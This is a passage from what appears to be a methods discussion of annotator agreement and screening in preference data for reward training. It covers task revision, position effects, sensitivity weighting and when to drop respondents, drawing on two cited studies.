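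Revising the task can also improve agreement without removing any annotators. In *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025), annotators labelled sentences for anti-autistic language over several rounds while the researchers changed the categories. Agreement rose from worse than chance to moderate. It was lowest when annotators compared sentences and highest when they chose between two labels, which suggests that comparisons are not always easier. But agreement can rise partly because people give up their own views. Half the annotators had marked certain sentences as ableist but not anti-autistic, and that label disappeared when the group labelled the sentences together.

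The arguments for and against screening are compatible if the team can judge a set of labels uninformative without concluding that the respondent has no preferences. It can then offer that person shorter texts, a recorded voice or comprehension questions. Often the team doesn't need to remove the labels, because a position term for each respondent keeps purely automatic taps from affecting the scores. Removal matters more in ordinary DPO, which would treat those taps as preferences.

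A sensible default is to keep everyone, model each person's position effect, and weight labels by sensitivity only after pulling the sensitivity estimates towards the group mean. The team should drop someone only if they still fail on clearly unequal pairs after more practice, under a rule set before seeing the results. It should report how many people it dropped and what support they needed, and fit the reward with and without them.

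*Results of Crowdsourcing Human Evaluation of Synthetic Simplification* reports nearly 25,000 answers from 384 people about Dutch texts, and removing outliers to raise agreement didn't change the main conclusions. But people had judged the simplified text clearer than the original in about 80% of cases, and removing a few respondents is unlikely to overturn a majority that large. With a dozen respondents and preferences close to 50%, as in HF4ATS, dropping three people could change which text gets the higher reward.
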